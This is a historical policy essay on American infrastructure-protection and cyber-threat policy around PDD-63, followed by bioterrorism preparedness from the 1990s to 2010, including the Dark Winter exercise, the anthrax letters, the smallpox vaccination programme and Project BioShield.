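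The FBI's director, Louis Freeh, drew a different lesson, telling the Senate that the case showed how hard it was to identify an intruder before an investigation had gathered the facts. This was also an argument for giving the work to the FBI. The Federalist Society's *Critical Infrastructure Protection* (1998) dates the creation of the FBI's National Infrastructure Protection Center to 27 February, the day after the searches. In December 1998 the Pentagon set up a joint task force to defend its networks, a decision Martelle attributes mainly to Eligible Receiver. After several reorganisations, the task force became part of today's Cyber Command.

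### Richard Clarke and PDD-63

Agencies were already reviewing the commission's report when the teenagers carried out the Solar Sunrise break-ins. The break-ins may have sped up the resulting directive, or made it harder for a reluctant department to block, but most of its content came from the commission. Clinton signed Presidential Decision Directive 63 on 22 May 1998, together with a companion directive on terrorism.

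The White House's *Presidential Decision Directive/NSC-63* (1998) set a goal of protecting critical infrastructure from deliberate attack within five years, so that any interruption would be "brief, infrequent, manageable" and confined to one area. It assigned each industry to a department, such as banks to the Treasury and electricity to the Department of Energy. Each department would work with an industry representative on a plan.

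Richard Clarke, a National Security Council official, became National Coordinator for Security, Infrastructure Protection and Counter-Terrorism. He chaired the group of senior officials carrying out the directive, joined cabinet members' meetings on infrastructure, and advised on agencies' security budgets. He could not order departments to act, so he had to persuade people, often by warning of a "digital Pearl Harbor". Clarke was a policy entrepreneur inside the government, and unlike the commissioners, whose work ended in October 1997, he could raise the subject every month. He kept a senior role on computer security under President George W. Bush until early 2003.

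PDD-63 had mixed results on the four signs of executive priority. The first sign is the directive itself, and the second is offices with staff, which were set up quickly. By October 1999 the FBI's centre had 79 FBI employees and 28 people from other agencies. The Commerce Department housed a smaller Critical Infrastructure Assurance Office to assemble the national plan, but departments had to lend it staff without reimbursement, and it was due to close in 2001 unless the president extended it.

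New money was harder to get. PDD-63 ordered a budget review and asked for recommendations. Bendrath reports that the FBI designated only 243 of its 11,639 agents for computer crime and had not filled even those posts.

The directive imposed duties on federal agencies but not on private companies, which owned most of the infrastructure. Every agency had 180 days to write a plan for protecting its own systems and two years to carry it out. The directive called for companies to participate voluntarily and allowed regulation only after "a material failure of the market". It encouraged industry to create an Information Sharing and Analysis Center, the clearing house that the commission had wanted. Banks opened the first one in October 1999, more than sixteen months after the directive, and the computer industry's began work in March 2001. The advisory council of business leaders was formed the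 day before Clinton left office. Many companies did not want the police or the intelligence agencies to know much about their systems, and they could hire security firms that worked faster.

### The civil liberties reaction

In October 1998 the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a Washington group that had fought the Clipper Chip, published a long critique of the commission, *Critical Infrastructure Protection and the Endangerment of Civil Liberties* (Madsen, 1998). Madsen presented the commission as the successor to Reagan's NSDD-145 and the work of the same agencies. He objected to its proposals to monitor networks, loosen limits on lie-detector tests for employees, keep more information secret and let the government hold spare encryption keys. Marc Rotenberg, the centre's director, wrote in the foreword that the proposals threatened liberty more than any single attack on infrastructure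 could.

Some of the charges are stronger than others. Madsen claims that military and intelligence representatives had a majority on the commission and its two supervisory and advisory committees taken together. Only four of the commission's 20 members worked for the Pentagon, the NSA or the CIA, or five counting Marsh, so the claim depends on the other two bodies or on people's earlier careers. Rotenberg said the commission had largely ignored the "year 2000" fault, which threatened to confuse computers when the date changed. The commission had discussed it, though mainly as an opportunity for hostile programmers, and had left the repair to other officials. But Rotenberg's centre was right that PDD-63 allowed the president to place the FBI's centre in support of the military or the intelligence agencies, so it was reasonable to ask about the limits on domestic surveillance.

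The Federal Intrusion Detection Network turned this complaint into a political problem. Moteff (2002), in *Critical Infrastructures*, explains that PDD-63 called for a national ability to detect attacks in progress, and that the Clinton administration proposed the network to help provide it. Sensors on civilian agencies' computers would report suspicious activity to a central point. In July 1999 the *New York Times* published details of a draft plan to send the data to the FBI's centre and to extend monitoring to private industries such as banking and telecommunications.

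Civil liberties groups and Republicans in Congress, including House majority leader Dick Armey, objected. Officials replied that the network would watch only the government's own computers. The national plan that Clinton published in January 2000 gave the analysis of attacks on civilian agencies to the General Services Administration, which manages federal buildings and purchasing, and the network never went into service. After 2003 the new Department of Homeland Security built a system called Einstein that did much the same job for federal agencies, without the FBI and, at first, with much less publicity.

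The resistance continued after the attacks of 11 September 2001. Moteff describes two orders that Bush signed that October, one creating an Office of Homeland Security and the other a board to protect the information systems behind critical infrastructure. The second largely continued PDD-63. Clarke became the board's chairman and spent the next year on a national strategy. Technology companies lobbied against requirements, and according to press reports at the time, officials dropped a proposal that internet providers supply their customers with firewalls. The *National Strategy to Secure Cyberspace*, published in February 2003, three months before PDD-63's five-year deadline, ruled out federal regulation as the main way to secure computer networks. It asked companies, universities and home users to do more.

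Clarke left the government at about the same time. He had won a directive, several offices and the attention of two presidents, but these gave him no power over the companies that ran the networks.

### Was the danger inflated?

Critics of these warnings, then and later, mostly accepted that computers were badly defended but disputed the claim that break-ins could lead to national catastrophe. Smith argued that computer viruses made poor weapons because they spread unpredictably and could infect the sender's allies. Smith added that corrupting a military database unnoticed would require an insider who knew how its users worked, and that an insider could simply take a hammer to the machine. Smith also pointed to financial interests. A Pentagon advisory report had recommended $580 million for research on computer security, and Duane Andrews, one of its main authors, was an executive at the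 contractor SAIC. Smith proposed that an independent group that kept no secrets and had no ties to vendors should assess the threat.

Bendrath, a German political scientist, complained that nobody in RAND's exercises had to ask how plausible the scenarios were. The official counts of attacks were also unreliable. Until 1998 the Pentagon recorded every attempt to open a remote connection as an attack, which he compared to counting knocks on a closed door. For 2000, the Pentagon's total for all the services was about 30,000, while Air Force investigators counted 14 serious cases in their own service. Bendrath knew of no hacker who had really damaged critical infrastructure.

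He also thought that the military language had largely failed, and called this a failed "securitization", using the Copenhagen School's term. Phrases such as "cyberwar" had put the subject on the agenda, but the policy that followed consisted of policing, voluntary cooperation and self-protection. Companies owned the networks, politicians of both parties disliked regulating the new economy, and the law restricted what soldiers could do at home. Myriam Dunn Cavelty, a Swiss scholar of security policy, later made a related argument in a book about the gap between the alarming language and the fairly ordinary measures. These critics disagree about the harm. Madsen saw the language as a route to surveillance, and *Beyond Cyber-Doom*, a later Mercatus Center paper, warns that such scenarios encourage counterproductive and even dangerous policies, while Bendrath advised other countries not to panic.

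The commission had never predicted an imminent attack, but it argued that waiting for one would cost more than preparing. Gorelick said that people gave the subject low priority because they did not see the danger in their everyday lives. In Issues in Science and Technology's *Forum* (1999), a correspondent agreed with Smith that hoaxes spread faster than real viruses and that many hackers meant no harm, but thought he had played down the threat.

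Later attacks by states tested both arguments. In December 2015, hackers whom the United States later identified as Russian military officers cut power to about 225,000 customers in Ukraine. The attack confirmed the commission's central claim that someone could disrupt a power grid through its computers. It also weakened Smith's argument about insiders, because the attackers had spent months in the companies' networks, remotely learning what an insider would have known. But staff restored power within hours by going to the substations and closing the breakers by hand.

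NotPetya, a destructive program that the same Russian service released in Ukraine in 2017, spread to companies around the world and caused damage that the White House estimated at more than $10 billion. It was an effective weapon, but it was as indiscriminate as Smith had expected and also hit Russian companies. In February 2024, American agencies reported that Chinese government hackers had broken into the networks of American energy, water, transport and communications companies, apparently to prepare to disrupt them in a future conflict. The commission had worried about this in 1997, when there was little evidence for it. The teenagers and terrorists described in many of the early warnings have done nothing comparable.

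## Bioterrorism before the anthrax letters, 1995–2001

### From a subway attack to smallpox

In 1984, members of a religious commune in Oregon put salmonella in restaurant salad bars to test whether they could keep voters home during a county election. They made 751 people ill and killed no one. No other biological attack on American civilians in the twentieth century came close to that size, so people who worried about bioterrorism had few precedents to cite.

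Many advocates of biodefense pointed to a chemical attack. On 20 March 1995 members of Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult, released the nerve agent sarin on Tokyo subway trains, killing more than a dozen people and injuring thousands. Investigators then learned that the cult had spent years trying to make biological weapons. In 1993 its members had sprayed anthrax from a Tokyo rooftop, but they used a harmless strain used to vaccinate animals, and nobody fell ill. Advocates stressed that a private group had wanted a biological weapon and tried to use it. Sceptics replied that the cult had failed repeatedly despite having money, trained scientists and little interference from the police.

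Senator Nunn's staff investigated the cult in 1995 and turned to the threat of computer attacks a few months later. The next year Nunn and two Republican colleagues, Richard Lugar and Pete Domenici, got a law passed to train emergency workers in the 120 largest American cities. The Pentagon ran the training at first, mainly for police and firefighters. That suited a chemical attack or a bomb, but doctors would be the first to notice a silent release of germs.

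Evidence of what a government could do with biological weapons was much stronger. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a Soviet military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people, and in 1992 President Boris Yeltsin admitted that the Soviet Union had kept a biological weapons programme in breach of a treaty. Ken Alibek, the programme's former deputy head, moved to the United States that year and began speaking publicly in 1998. Nunn later told Congress that the programme had employed 70,000 people at its peak and made twenty tons of smallpox.

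Smallpox alarmed the experts most. The World Health Organization had eradicated the disease by 1980, and American doctors had stopped routine vaccination in 1972, so most of the population had little or no protection. Lakoff's *Unprepared*, a history of epidemic preparedness, describes a 1999 meeting at which government biodefense experts agreed unanimously that smallpox was the threat to address first. They chose it because of the harm an attack would do, although they did not think one was likely. Clinton's infrastructure commission had reasoned the same way about hackers. The experts could only guess whether any terrorist had the virus. Joshua Lederberg, who had won a Nobel Prize for work on the genetics of bacteria, suspected that old samples might survive in laboratories in a hundred countries.

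### A novel in the White House

Lederberg had been warning about biological weapons since the 1960s, and in 1998 Clinton was unusually receptive. The president had just read *The Cobra Event*, a 1997 thriller by Richard Preston in which a lone scientist attacks New York with an engineered virus, and had asked intelligence officials whether the plot was plausible. On 10 April Lederberg and several other experts briefed him at the White House, and they later proposed a national stockpile of vaccines and drugs. Clinton announced the stockpile on 22 May, in the same speech as his directive on critical infrastructure. In June he asked Congress for an extra $294 million for defence against biological and chemical attack, and Congress provided $51 million to start the stockpile.

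Like the story of Reagan and *WarGames*, this one doesn't fully explain the policy. Nunn's training law dated from 1996, and the Pentagon had decided in December 1997 to vaccinate all its troops against anthrax. Alibek was giving interviews in the same weeks that Clinton was asking about the book. The novel probably did more to win the president's personal attention, and so speed up the policy, than to create it. It also helped that the scientists proposed a remedy the government could buy. One of them, Thomas Monath, worked for the vaccine company OraVax. In 2000 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) gave the firm, soon renamed Acambis, a contract for 40 million doses of new smallpox vaccine. Monath was a vaccine expert and few companies could have done the work, but critics could fairly ask whether he should have been advising on the purchase.

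### The Hopkins center

D. A. Henderson, the epidemiologist who had directed the eradication of smallpox, founded the Johns Hopkins Center for Civilian Biodefense Studies in 1998. The Alfred P. Sloan Foundation began a bioterrorism programme in 2000 and became one of the center's main backers. Its funding let the staff choose their own subjects and hold meetings that no single agency had ordered.

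The center's main achievement before 2001 was getting doctors and security officials to discuss the same problem. Defence strategists were not used to thinking of disease as a weapon, and few public health officials had dealt with the National Security Council. In February 1999 the center held a national symposium for both groups. CDC's journal *Emerging Infectious Diseases* printed papers from it, including one in which Tara O'Toole, a physician and former assistant secretary of energy, imagined a smallpox attack, and a fictional anthrax case by her colleague Thomas Inglesby. Henderson also led a working group of academic, military and government experts that published consensus advice on anthrax, smallpox and plague in a leading medical journal. In Haas's terms the group came closer to an epistemic community than the people who had warned about hackers, because its members shared professional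 standards and a large body of evidence about the diseases, though they had no comparable evidence about terrorists.

In *Bioterrorism as a public health threat*, Henderson argued that hardly any American doctors had seen a case of smallpox, plague or anthrax, and that few laboratories could promptly confirm one. The claim was easy to check and did not depend on who might attack. It also gave public health departments, short of money for years, a reason to join the campaign.

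Government exercises had already pointed to similar problems. In May 2000 federal officials ran TOPOFF, which included a simulated outbreak of plague in Denver. But busy officials rarely read reports on exercises, and O'Toole and her colleagues wanted something that would affect senior people emotionally.

### Dark Winter

The Dark Winter exercise took place at Andrews Air Force Base, outside Washington, on 22 and 23 June 2001. According to *Dark Winter*, published by the Hopkins center, now called the Center for Health Security, the idea came from John Hamre. He had championed the Pentagon's hacking exercise as deputy defense secretary and now ran the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. O'Toole and Inglesby wrote the scenario with Randy Larsen and Mark DeMier of ANSER, a non-profit research institute that works mainly for the government. Two non-profits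 paid for the exercise, the Memorial Institute for the Prevention of Terrorism in Oklahoma City and the McCormick Tribune Foundation. Hamre assured Congress that no government money was involved, although the Memorial Institute depended largely on funds that Congress had appropriated.

Nunn, who chaired the CSIS board, played the president. James Woolsey and William Sessions played their former roles as directors of the CIA and the FBI. Margaret Hamburg, a former health commissioner of New York City, played the health secretary, and Frank Keating, the governor of Oklahoma, played himself. Five journalists questioned the president at a mock press conference. One was Judith Miller of the *New York Times*, who was finishing a book on germ weapons. The organisers wanted former officials partly because serving officials would trust their account of the experience.

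The final script of *Dark Winter* (2001), an exercise by the Johns Hopkins Center for Civilian Biodefense, is set in three meetings of the National Security Council in December 2002. The players arrived for the first, on 9 December, expecting to discuss Iraqi troops on the Kuwaiti border. They learned instead that doctors had confirmed 20 cases of smallpox in Oklahoma City and suspected 30 more there and in Georgia and Pennsylvania. Smallpox kills about 30 percent of those who catch it and had no treatment. Vaccination can save people only in the first few days after exposure. Symptoms take 9 to 17 days to appear, so the attackers had probably struck around 1 December, and the people they infected could be anywhere.

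The country had 12 million doses of vaccine, about one for every 23 people. Advisers offered three plans, each of which reserved 2.5 million doses for the armed forces:

- Vaccinate only patients' contacts and key workers, which would leave 8.9 million doses.
- Vaccinate everyone in the three affected cities, which would leave 6.1 million.
- Vaccinate the three cities and also send a supply to every state, which would leave 1.4 million.

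The council chose a plan close to the first one, ring vaccination, which protects the people around each case. Nunn refused Keating's request for enough vaccine for all 3.5 million Oklahomans. He also refused the defense secretary's request for doses for every member of the armed forces, wherever they were.

By the second meeting, set on 15 December, there were 2,000 cases in 15 states and 300 people had died. Only 1.25 million doses of vaccine remained. Keating had closed his state's airports and roads to most traffic, and the governor of Texas had sent his National Guard to close the border with Oklahoma. Nunn's security advisers urged him to take command of the Texas Guard. When Keating defended the rights of states, the player acting as attorney general replied that "this question got settled at Appomattox", where the Confederate army had surrendered in 1865. Nunn decided not to take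 command because he feared that troops who believed they were protecting their families might ignore an order from Washington. He sent Keating out of the room to negotiate with Texas.

At the last meeting, on 22 December, the players heard of 16,000 cases in 25 states and ten other countries. A thousand people had died, 200 of them from the vaccine. The vaccine had run out, and new supplies were at least four weeks away. Anonymous letters to newspapers demanded that American forces leave Saudi Arabia and the Persian Gulf. One slide projected 3 million cases and 1 million deaths by 6 February. The exercise ended with the crisis unresolved.

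### Selling the lesson to Congress

On 23 July Hamre, Nunn, Keating, Hamburg and Jerome Hauer, who had played the emergency management director, appeared before a House subcommittee chaired by Christopher Shays, a Connecticut Republican. They showed the mock news broadcasts. According to the transcript, the House Committee on Government Reform's *Combating Terrorism* (2002), Hamre reminded viewers more than once that none of it had happened. He said the players had expected to discuss the mechanics of government but ended up asking "how do we save democracy in America?" Shays said he felt as if he were in the middle of a film and wanted to know how it ended.

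Nunn made twelve recommendations in his written statement, *Prepared Testimony of Senator Nunn Regarding Biological Weapons Threat*, including a larger and more dispersed drug stockpile, plans for a surge of hospital patients, more vaccine research, help for former Soviet weapons scientists, and updated quarantine laws. He also wanted health officials to have a regular place in national security decisions. At a budget meeting a few years earlier, he said, the chairman had greeted the people from the FBI, the CIA and the Pentagon, then asked an assistant secretary of health, "What are you doing here?"

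His best political argument was that the money would be useful even if no attack came, because disease surveillance and spare hospital capacity also help in a natural epidemic. Cybersecurity advocates had seldom been able to offer companies a similar benefit. The argument also appealed to both parties. John Tierney, a Massachusetts Democrat, complained at the hearing about spending on missile defence, and Shays agreed that if he could fund only one of the two, he would choose defence against bioterrorism.

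### Ten new cases or three?

The epidemic grew so fast because each infected person infected about ten others. Players were told that a single patient had historically infected 13 to 20 others. Nunn told the House the figure was ten to twenty, and Hamre said that every patient "probably is going to infect 10 more".

Published estimates were mostly lower. In December 2001, six months after the exercise, the British researchers Raymond Gani and Steve Leach reported in *Nature* that, without control measures, each case in an unvaccinated population had usually led to 3.5 to 6 others. They thought the number might briefly reach 10 to 12 in a modern outbreak, until doctors recognised the disease and hospitals began isolating patients, according to CIDRAP News' *Early in a smallpox outbreak, each patient could infect 10 to 12* (2001). *Transmission patterns of smallpox* (Bhatnagar, Stoto and colleagues,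 2006) reviewed 51 outbreaks in Europe and North America after the Second World War. The median patient in the first generation infected two people, with a range of 0 to 38.

The difference grows with each generation of cases. The designers assumed that the original attack infected 3,000 people and that a new generation of cases appeared every 17 days. The middle column below follows Gani and Leach's reasoning, with each case infecting ten others until doctors identify the disease and three after that.

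| Generation and date it ends | Ten per case | Ten, then three | Three per case |
|---|---|---|---|
| First, 17 December | 3,000 | 3,000 | 3,000 |
| Second, 3 January | 30,000 | 30,000 | 9,000 |
| Third, 20 January | 300,000 | 90,000 | 27,000 |
| Fourth, 6 February | 3,000,000 | 270,000 | 81,000 |
| All cases | 3,333,000 | 393,000 | 120,000 |
| Deaths at 30 percent | about 1,000,000 | about 118,000 | 36,000 |

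The fourth generation of cases is 37 times larger at ten infections per case than at three. At six per case, the top of the usual historical range, it reaches 648,000 cases. The attack would be a disaster even in the lowest column, with 36,000 deaths, but the choice of ten made the epidemic look unstoppable.

The projection also left out the players' efforts. By the last meeting the imaginary government had closed schools, restricted travel and used up its vaccine. Hamburg told a Senate subcommittee in October 2001 that the number of cases would grow tenfold every two to three weeks "without effective intervention" (*Testimony of Margaret A. Hamburg, M.D.*). The slide with the 3 million cases carried a note that the numbers were "highly speculative". When Hamre presented the first three generations of cases to the House, he gave the figures without the note, much as the Pentagon's figure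 of 250,000 attacks had been repeated without its caveats in 1996.

The vaccine ran out largely because of a decision by the controllers who ran the exercise, and transmission had little to do with it. Between the first and second meetings, they announced that political pressure had forced the government to vaccinate more widely. They sent a million doses to each of the three states first attacked and half a million to each of twelve others, which used 9 million of the 12 million doses. The players had not chosen this, and Lakoff concludes that no decision open to them could have averted disaster.

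The vaccine shortage was real, however. The script assumed about 100 contacts for each patient, and at that rate 12 million doses would cover 120,000 cases, exactly the total in the last column. Governments have usually vaccinated far more people per case. *Modeling potential responses to smallpox as a bioterrorist weapon*, a CDC study from 2001, found a median of 2,155 people vaccinated per case in 14 past outbreaks. It estimated that officials would need about 9 million doses for an outbreak that began with only 100 infected people. Dark Winter started with thirty times as many, so the finding that the country needed more vaccine holds at either rate.

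### The critics and the designers

Milton Leitenberg, an expert on biological weapons at the University of Maryland, told Fox News (2009) that the designers had tripled the normal transmission rate, guaranteeing a "disastrous outcome". He also thought that exaggeration was dangerous because it might give terrorists the idea. Senator Carl Levin of Michigan brought up the transmission rate in 2009, when President Barack Obama nominated O'Toole to run science at the Department of Homeland Security. Other senators were more concerned about her links to industry. According to an article printed in the Congressional Record (2009), she had not reported her work for a lobbying group that was funded by drug companies and wanted more spending on biodefense. The Senate confirmed her that November.

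Susan Wright, a historian of science, argued more broadly in 2006 that officials and a small circle of advisers had created the link between terrorists and biological weapons during the Clinton years, by dwelling on the country's vulnerability and paying much less attention to what terrorists wanted or could do. Her argument fits the 1999 meeting on smallpox well. It fits Aum Shinrikyo less well, because the group's members plainly wanted such weapons, although they couldn't make them work.

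The anthropologist Ronald Barrett questioned the historical model behind Dark Winter. The designers had studied 34 European smallpox outbreaks and based their transmission rate on the 1972 outbreak in Yugoslavia, where one infected traveller started an epidemic and the government responded with quarantines and 18 million vaccinations. Barrett pointed out that the disease had spread mainly among Kosovan Albanians, a marginalised group with poor public health services. He concluded that governments should provide those services before an epidemic, whereas the players in Dark Winter spent much of their time on troops and borders.

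*Shining Light on "Dark Winter"* (O'Toole, Mair and Inglesby, 2002) offers an answer to the complaint about numbers by describing the exercise's purpose as examining the challenges that senior policymakers would face, which is different from forecasting an epidemic. On this view, the designers needed a crisis severe enough to force hard choices. This defence works for several of the findings, because at any plausible transmission rate officials would have to decide who gets scarce vaccine, whether a governor may close a state border, and who speaks to the public.

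The argument that the exercise was only meant to test decisions fits less well with how the participants used it. The designers also said they wanted to "catalyze actions", and they showed Congress the frightening totals. Hamburg called the assumptions plausible and "even conservative", a claim that a test of decisions didn't require. The script gave some reasons for a high transmission rate: few Americans were immune, and people travelled far more than in the past. But Gani and Leach had accounted for low immunity and still estimated four to six new infections per case in most settings.

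### Where things stood on 10 September 2001

Clinton's 1998 directive on terrorism covered biological attacks, but no president had issued a directive on biodefense alone. CDC had set up an Office of Bioterrorism Preparedness and Response, and in July 2001 the health secretary, Tommy Thompson, appointed Scott Lillibridge, who had observed Dark Winter, as his bioterrorism adviser. But nobody had authority over all the agencies involved. At the July hearing, Keating and Hauer wanted the Federal Emergency Management Agency to lead, Nunn thought it lacked medical expertise, and Hamre reported that President Bush had already chosen it.

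Before the Dark Winter exercise, CDC was already giving local health departments about $40 million a year and had a smallpox vaccine contract worth about $350 million, with the first doses due in 2004 or 2005. The exercise therefore cannot have caused either. Hamburg complained that only a very small part of the roughly $10 billion counterterrorism budget for 2001 went to the core work of preparing for a biological attack.

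The campaign achieved least in imposing binding duties on others. In 1995 Larry Wayne Harris, a microbiologist with links to white supremacists, bought plague bacteria by mail from a commercial supplier. Congress responded with a law in 1996, and from 1997 laboratories had to register with CDC if they shipped or received any of a few dozen listed germs and toxins, but not if they only kept them.

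Hardly anyone outside Washington had heard of Dark Winter. Nunn described it again to the Senate Foreign Relations Committee on 5 September. VOA's *Security Experts Warn* (2001) reported that several experts told Congress that day that the country was unprepared for a biological attack. According to Pitt Med, the magazine of the University of Pittsburgh's medical school, most people who knew about the exercise were not especially alarmed. Vice President Dick Cheney watched the tapes and asked for a briefing only after 11 September.

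## Biodefense money and its critics, 2001–2010

### Five deaths and a ready list

On 4 October 2001 health officials announced that a photo editor at a tabloid publisher in Florida had inhalational anthrax. He died the next day. Someone had posted at least four letters containing anthrax spores, and possibly a fifth, to news organisations and two senators. The National Research Council's *Review of the Scientific Approaches Used During the FBI's Investigation* (2011) puts the toll at 22 cases by 20 November. Eleven people had inhaled the spores, five of whom died, and the other eleven had been infected through the skin.

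The anthrax letters made far fewer people ill than the salmonella in Oregon's salad bars did in 1984, but they had a much greater effect on policy. They arrived within weeks of the attacks on New York and Washington and forced senators out of their offices. For years nobody outside the investigation knew who had sent them, so officials could imagine whichever attacker they feared most.

Advocates and their allies had already prepared proposals. In November 2000 Congress had passed a law, sponsored by Senators Bill Frist and Edward Kennedy, that authorised grants to strengthen health departments, but Congress had provided little money. Nunn had given the House his twelve recommendations in July 2001. In November 2001 the health secretary, Tommy Thompson, recruited D. A. Henderson, founder of the Hopkins center, to run a new Office of Public Health Preparedness. Jerome Hauer, who had taken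 part in Dark Winter, succeeded him in 2002.

On 10 January 2002 President Bush signed an emergency appropriation of $2.9 billion for defence against bioterrorism. *Giants on Clay Feet*, a history of public health laboratories, reports that $1.1 billion of it went to disease surveillance, hospital capacity and similar preparations. In February Bush visited Pittsburgh to promote his next budget, and officials of the University of Pittsburgh Medical Center showed him a computer system for spotting outbreaks. KFF Health News' *Bush, Thompson Promote Bioterrorism Defense Funding Request on Visit to Pittsburgh* gives his bioterrorism request as $5.9 billion, a rise of 319 percent. That rise implies a base of $1.4 billion, which must exclude the emergency money.

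### Counting the money

The best-known tally of civilian biodefense spending came from its advocates. Most of the Hopkins center's leaders moved to the University of Pittsburgh Medical Center in 2003, and their new center published a count every year. *Federal Agency Biodefense Funding, FY2013-FY2014* (Sell and Watson 2013) continues the series but combines the first five years into one figure. The best source for separate years is a table in *Federal Funding for Biological Weapons Prevention and Defense* (2007), published by the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, a Washington group that wanted more spent on preventing attacks. The table includes military programmes, so the first five rows below leave out the Defense Department.

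| Fiscal year | Civilian biodefense, $ billions | Project BioShield's share, $ billions |
|---|---|---|
| 2001 | 0.6 | – |
| 2002 | 3.9 | – |
| 2003 | 4.6 | – |
| 2004 | 6.0 | 0.9 |
| 2005 | 8.2 | 2.5 |
| 2006 | 5.8 | – |
| 2007 | 5.5 | – |
| 2008 | 5.5 | – |
| 2009 | 8.2 | 2.2 |
| 2010 | 5.7 | – |

The two sources agree reasonably well. The first five rows total $23.2 billion, compared with $24.4 billion in Sell and Watson's count, which includes some Defense Department programmes that protect civilians.

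Spending rose more sharply than the first two rows suggest. Fiscal year 2001 ended on 30 September, before anyone had diagnosed an anthrax case, yet its total includes $175 million for the Postal Service, presumably from the emergency money that Congress approved after 11 September. Without that $175 million, the 2001 total is about $420 million, and spending rose roughly ninefold in a year.

Most disasters draw attention only briefly, but civilian biodefense received more than $5 billion every year from 2004 to 2010. Health departments, universities and drug companies across the country now received some of this funding and had a reason to defend it, the kind of politics Lowi expected when a government hands out money.

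### What the letters would have produced anyway

Some measures followed so directly from the letters that they needed no advocate. By 2005 the Postal Service had received nearly $1.3 billion to clean and protect the mail. The USA PATRIOT Act, passed in October 2001, made it a crime to possess a dangerous germ or toxin without a peaceful purpose.

The Public Health Security and Bioterrorism Preparedness and Response Act, which Bush signed in June 2002, is a mixed case. *Chemical or Biological Terrorist Attacks*, a review of hospital preparedness, puts the package at $4.6 billion, mainly for medicines, vaccines and the security of water supplies. Its public health provisions built on the Frist–Kennedy law, so those ideas predate the letters. Laboratories now had to register even if they only kept a listed germ, and the government would check the background of anyone with access. Food companies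 had to register with the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), and larger water utilities had to assess their weak points. An attack with a laboratory strain would probably have led to the laboratory rules in any case, because the FBI began its inquiry without a list of who held anthrax.

The advocates left their clearest mark on policy with smallpox. Anthrax does not pass from person to person, and nothing in the letters pointed to a contagious virus. Yet on 28 November 2001 the government ordered another 155 million doses of smallpox vaccine from Acambis for $428 million, to have enough for every American. Experts had put smallpox at the top of their list in 1999, Dark Winter had dramatised the vaccine shortage, and the government had held a contract with Acambis since 2000. Officials may instead have come to smallpox through the intelligence agencies, out of fear that Iraq had kept the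 virus. Even then, the vaccine would have taken longer to arrive without the 2000 contract.

In April 2004 Bush issued *Biodefense for the 21st Century*, the first presidential directive on the subject. Within three years of the anthrax letters, biodefense had all four signs of executive priority. After two decades, the campaign on computer attacks had still not led the government to impose general duties on the companies that ran the networks.

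### The smallpox vaccination drive

On 13 December 2002 Bush announced that the armed forces would vaccinate selected troops against smallpox and that the government would offer the vaccine to health and emergency workers. The Institute of Medicine's *The Smallpox Vaccination Program* (2005), by a committee that advised CDC during the programme, describes the plan as health officials understood it. About 500,000 members of hospital and public health teams would receive the vaccine within 30 days. Up to 10 million other health workers, police officers and firefighters would follow, and from 2004 any member of the public who insisted could have it.

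Vaccination began on 24 January 2003. By the end of 2004, fewer than 40,000 civilians had taken part, less than 8 percent of the initial target. The armed forces, which could make vaccination compulsory, vaccinated more than 450,000 people in roughly the first six months, so neither supplying the vaccine nor administering it was the main obstacle.

In two surveys from late 2002, 61 and 73 percent of the hospital and emergency staff who responded said they would accept the vaccine. But it contained a live virus with well-known side effects, and it would help only if there was an attack, which the president said he had no information about. The federal government had no plan to compensate people injured by the vaccine until April 2003. Thompson estimated that about a third of hospitals would opt out. Some hospitals feared that vaccinated staff would infect patients with weak immune systems,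 and others worried about losing staff to sick leave.

In late March two vaccinated civilians and one vaccinated serviceman died of heart attacks. Later research showed that a group that size would have had about as many such deaths without the vaccine. Several other people developed heart inflammation, which the vaccine probably did cause, at least among the troops. The number of volunteers fell from between 3,000 and 5,000 a week to fewer than 1,500, then to a few hundred. Five people received the vaccine in all of August 2004.

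The smallpox vaccination targets were also poorly supported. In June 2002 CDC's outside advisers on immunisation recommended vaccinating up to 20,000 people. In October, after newspapers had reported that the White House was considering 500,000, the advisers adopted that number. Their chairman called it a "back-of-the-envelope" calculation, based on about 5,100 hospitals with roughly 100 staff each. The later phases went beyond anything the advisers or the main medical associations had recommended. According to several journalists, Vice President Cheney, who had watched the Dark Winter tapes, wanted to vaccinate the whole country.

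The Institute of Medicine's *Lessons Learned from the Smallpox Vaccination Program* blames the program's failure mainly on the government's refusal to explain itself. Officials never told health departments why smallpox came first or why vaccination was urgent, and the committee thought that someone near the top of the executive branch had restricted what CDC could say. Some hospital managers suspected there was secret evidence of an attack, while others saw no evidence and stayed out. The program also damaged the preparations it was meant to strengthen. In a March 2003 survey, 79 percent of local health agencies said smallpox work had hurt their other planning for bioterrorism, and some had delayed childhood immunisations or cancelled family planning clinics.

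Advocates had spent years getting health officials included in discussions with the security agencies. In this case health officials were included, but the security agencies made the decision and kept the reasons secret. Health officials had gained money but lost some control, as the Copenhagen School's theory would suggest.

### BioShield, VaxGen and BARDA

Governments are almost the only customers for a drug against anthrax or smallpox, so companies had little reason to spend hundreds of millions of dollars developing one. In January 2003 Bush proposed Project BioShield to create a market. Congress set aside $5.6 billion for ten years and passed the Project BioShield Act in July 2004.

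The Congressional Research Service's *The Project BioShield Act* explains how the act works. The Department of Homeland Security determines that a particular germ, poison or form of radiation threatens enough people to affect national security. The health department may then promise to buy a set quantity of a drug or vaccine at a set price, years before the product is ready. The company develops it largely at its own risk and is paid on delivery. The act also let the health secretary allow the use of unapproved products in an emergency if it was reasonable to believe they might work, their likely benefits outweighed their risks, and no adequate approved alternative was available.

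The first contract was the largest, and it failed. In November 2004 the health department promised VaxGen, a small California company, $877.5 million for 75 million doses of a new anthrax vaccine. The existing vaccine required six doses over 18 months, but VaxGen's needed three, so the order would have protected 25 million people. The company had two years to deliver the first 25 million doses and would receive no money until it did.

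GAO's *Project Bioshield* (2007) identifies three causes of the failure. First, officials bought a vaccine that was still at an early stage of development. They told the auditors that they had wanted to show the public that a better vaccine was coming, and had been 80 to 90 percent confident of success, a subjective estimate. Second, VaxGen's managers signed the contract even though they knew their chances were poor. Third, the FDA had not yet defined what data it would need before allowing emergency use, so nobody knew exactly what the company had to prove.

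In November 2006 the FDA stopped VaxGen from starting its next clinical trial because the vaccine might lose its strength during the study. The company missed the deadline for the trial, and the health department cancelled the contract on 19 December. CIDRAP News' *HHS cancels VaxGen anthrax vaccine contract* (2006) notes that Bush signed a law to repair the programme the same day. The law created the Biomedical Advanced Research and Development Authority (BARDA), an office in the health department that could pay companies as they reached stages of development rather than only on delivery.

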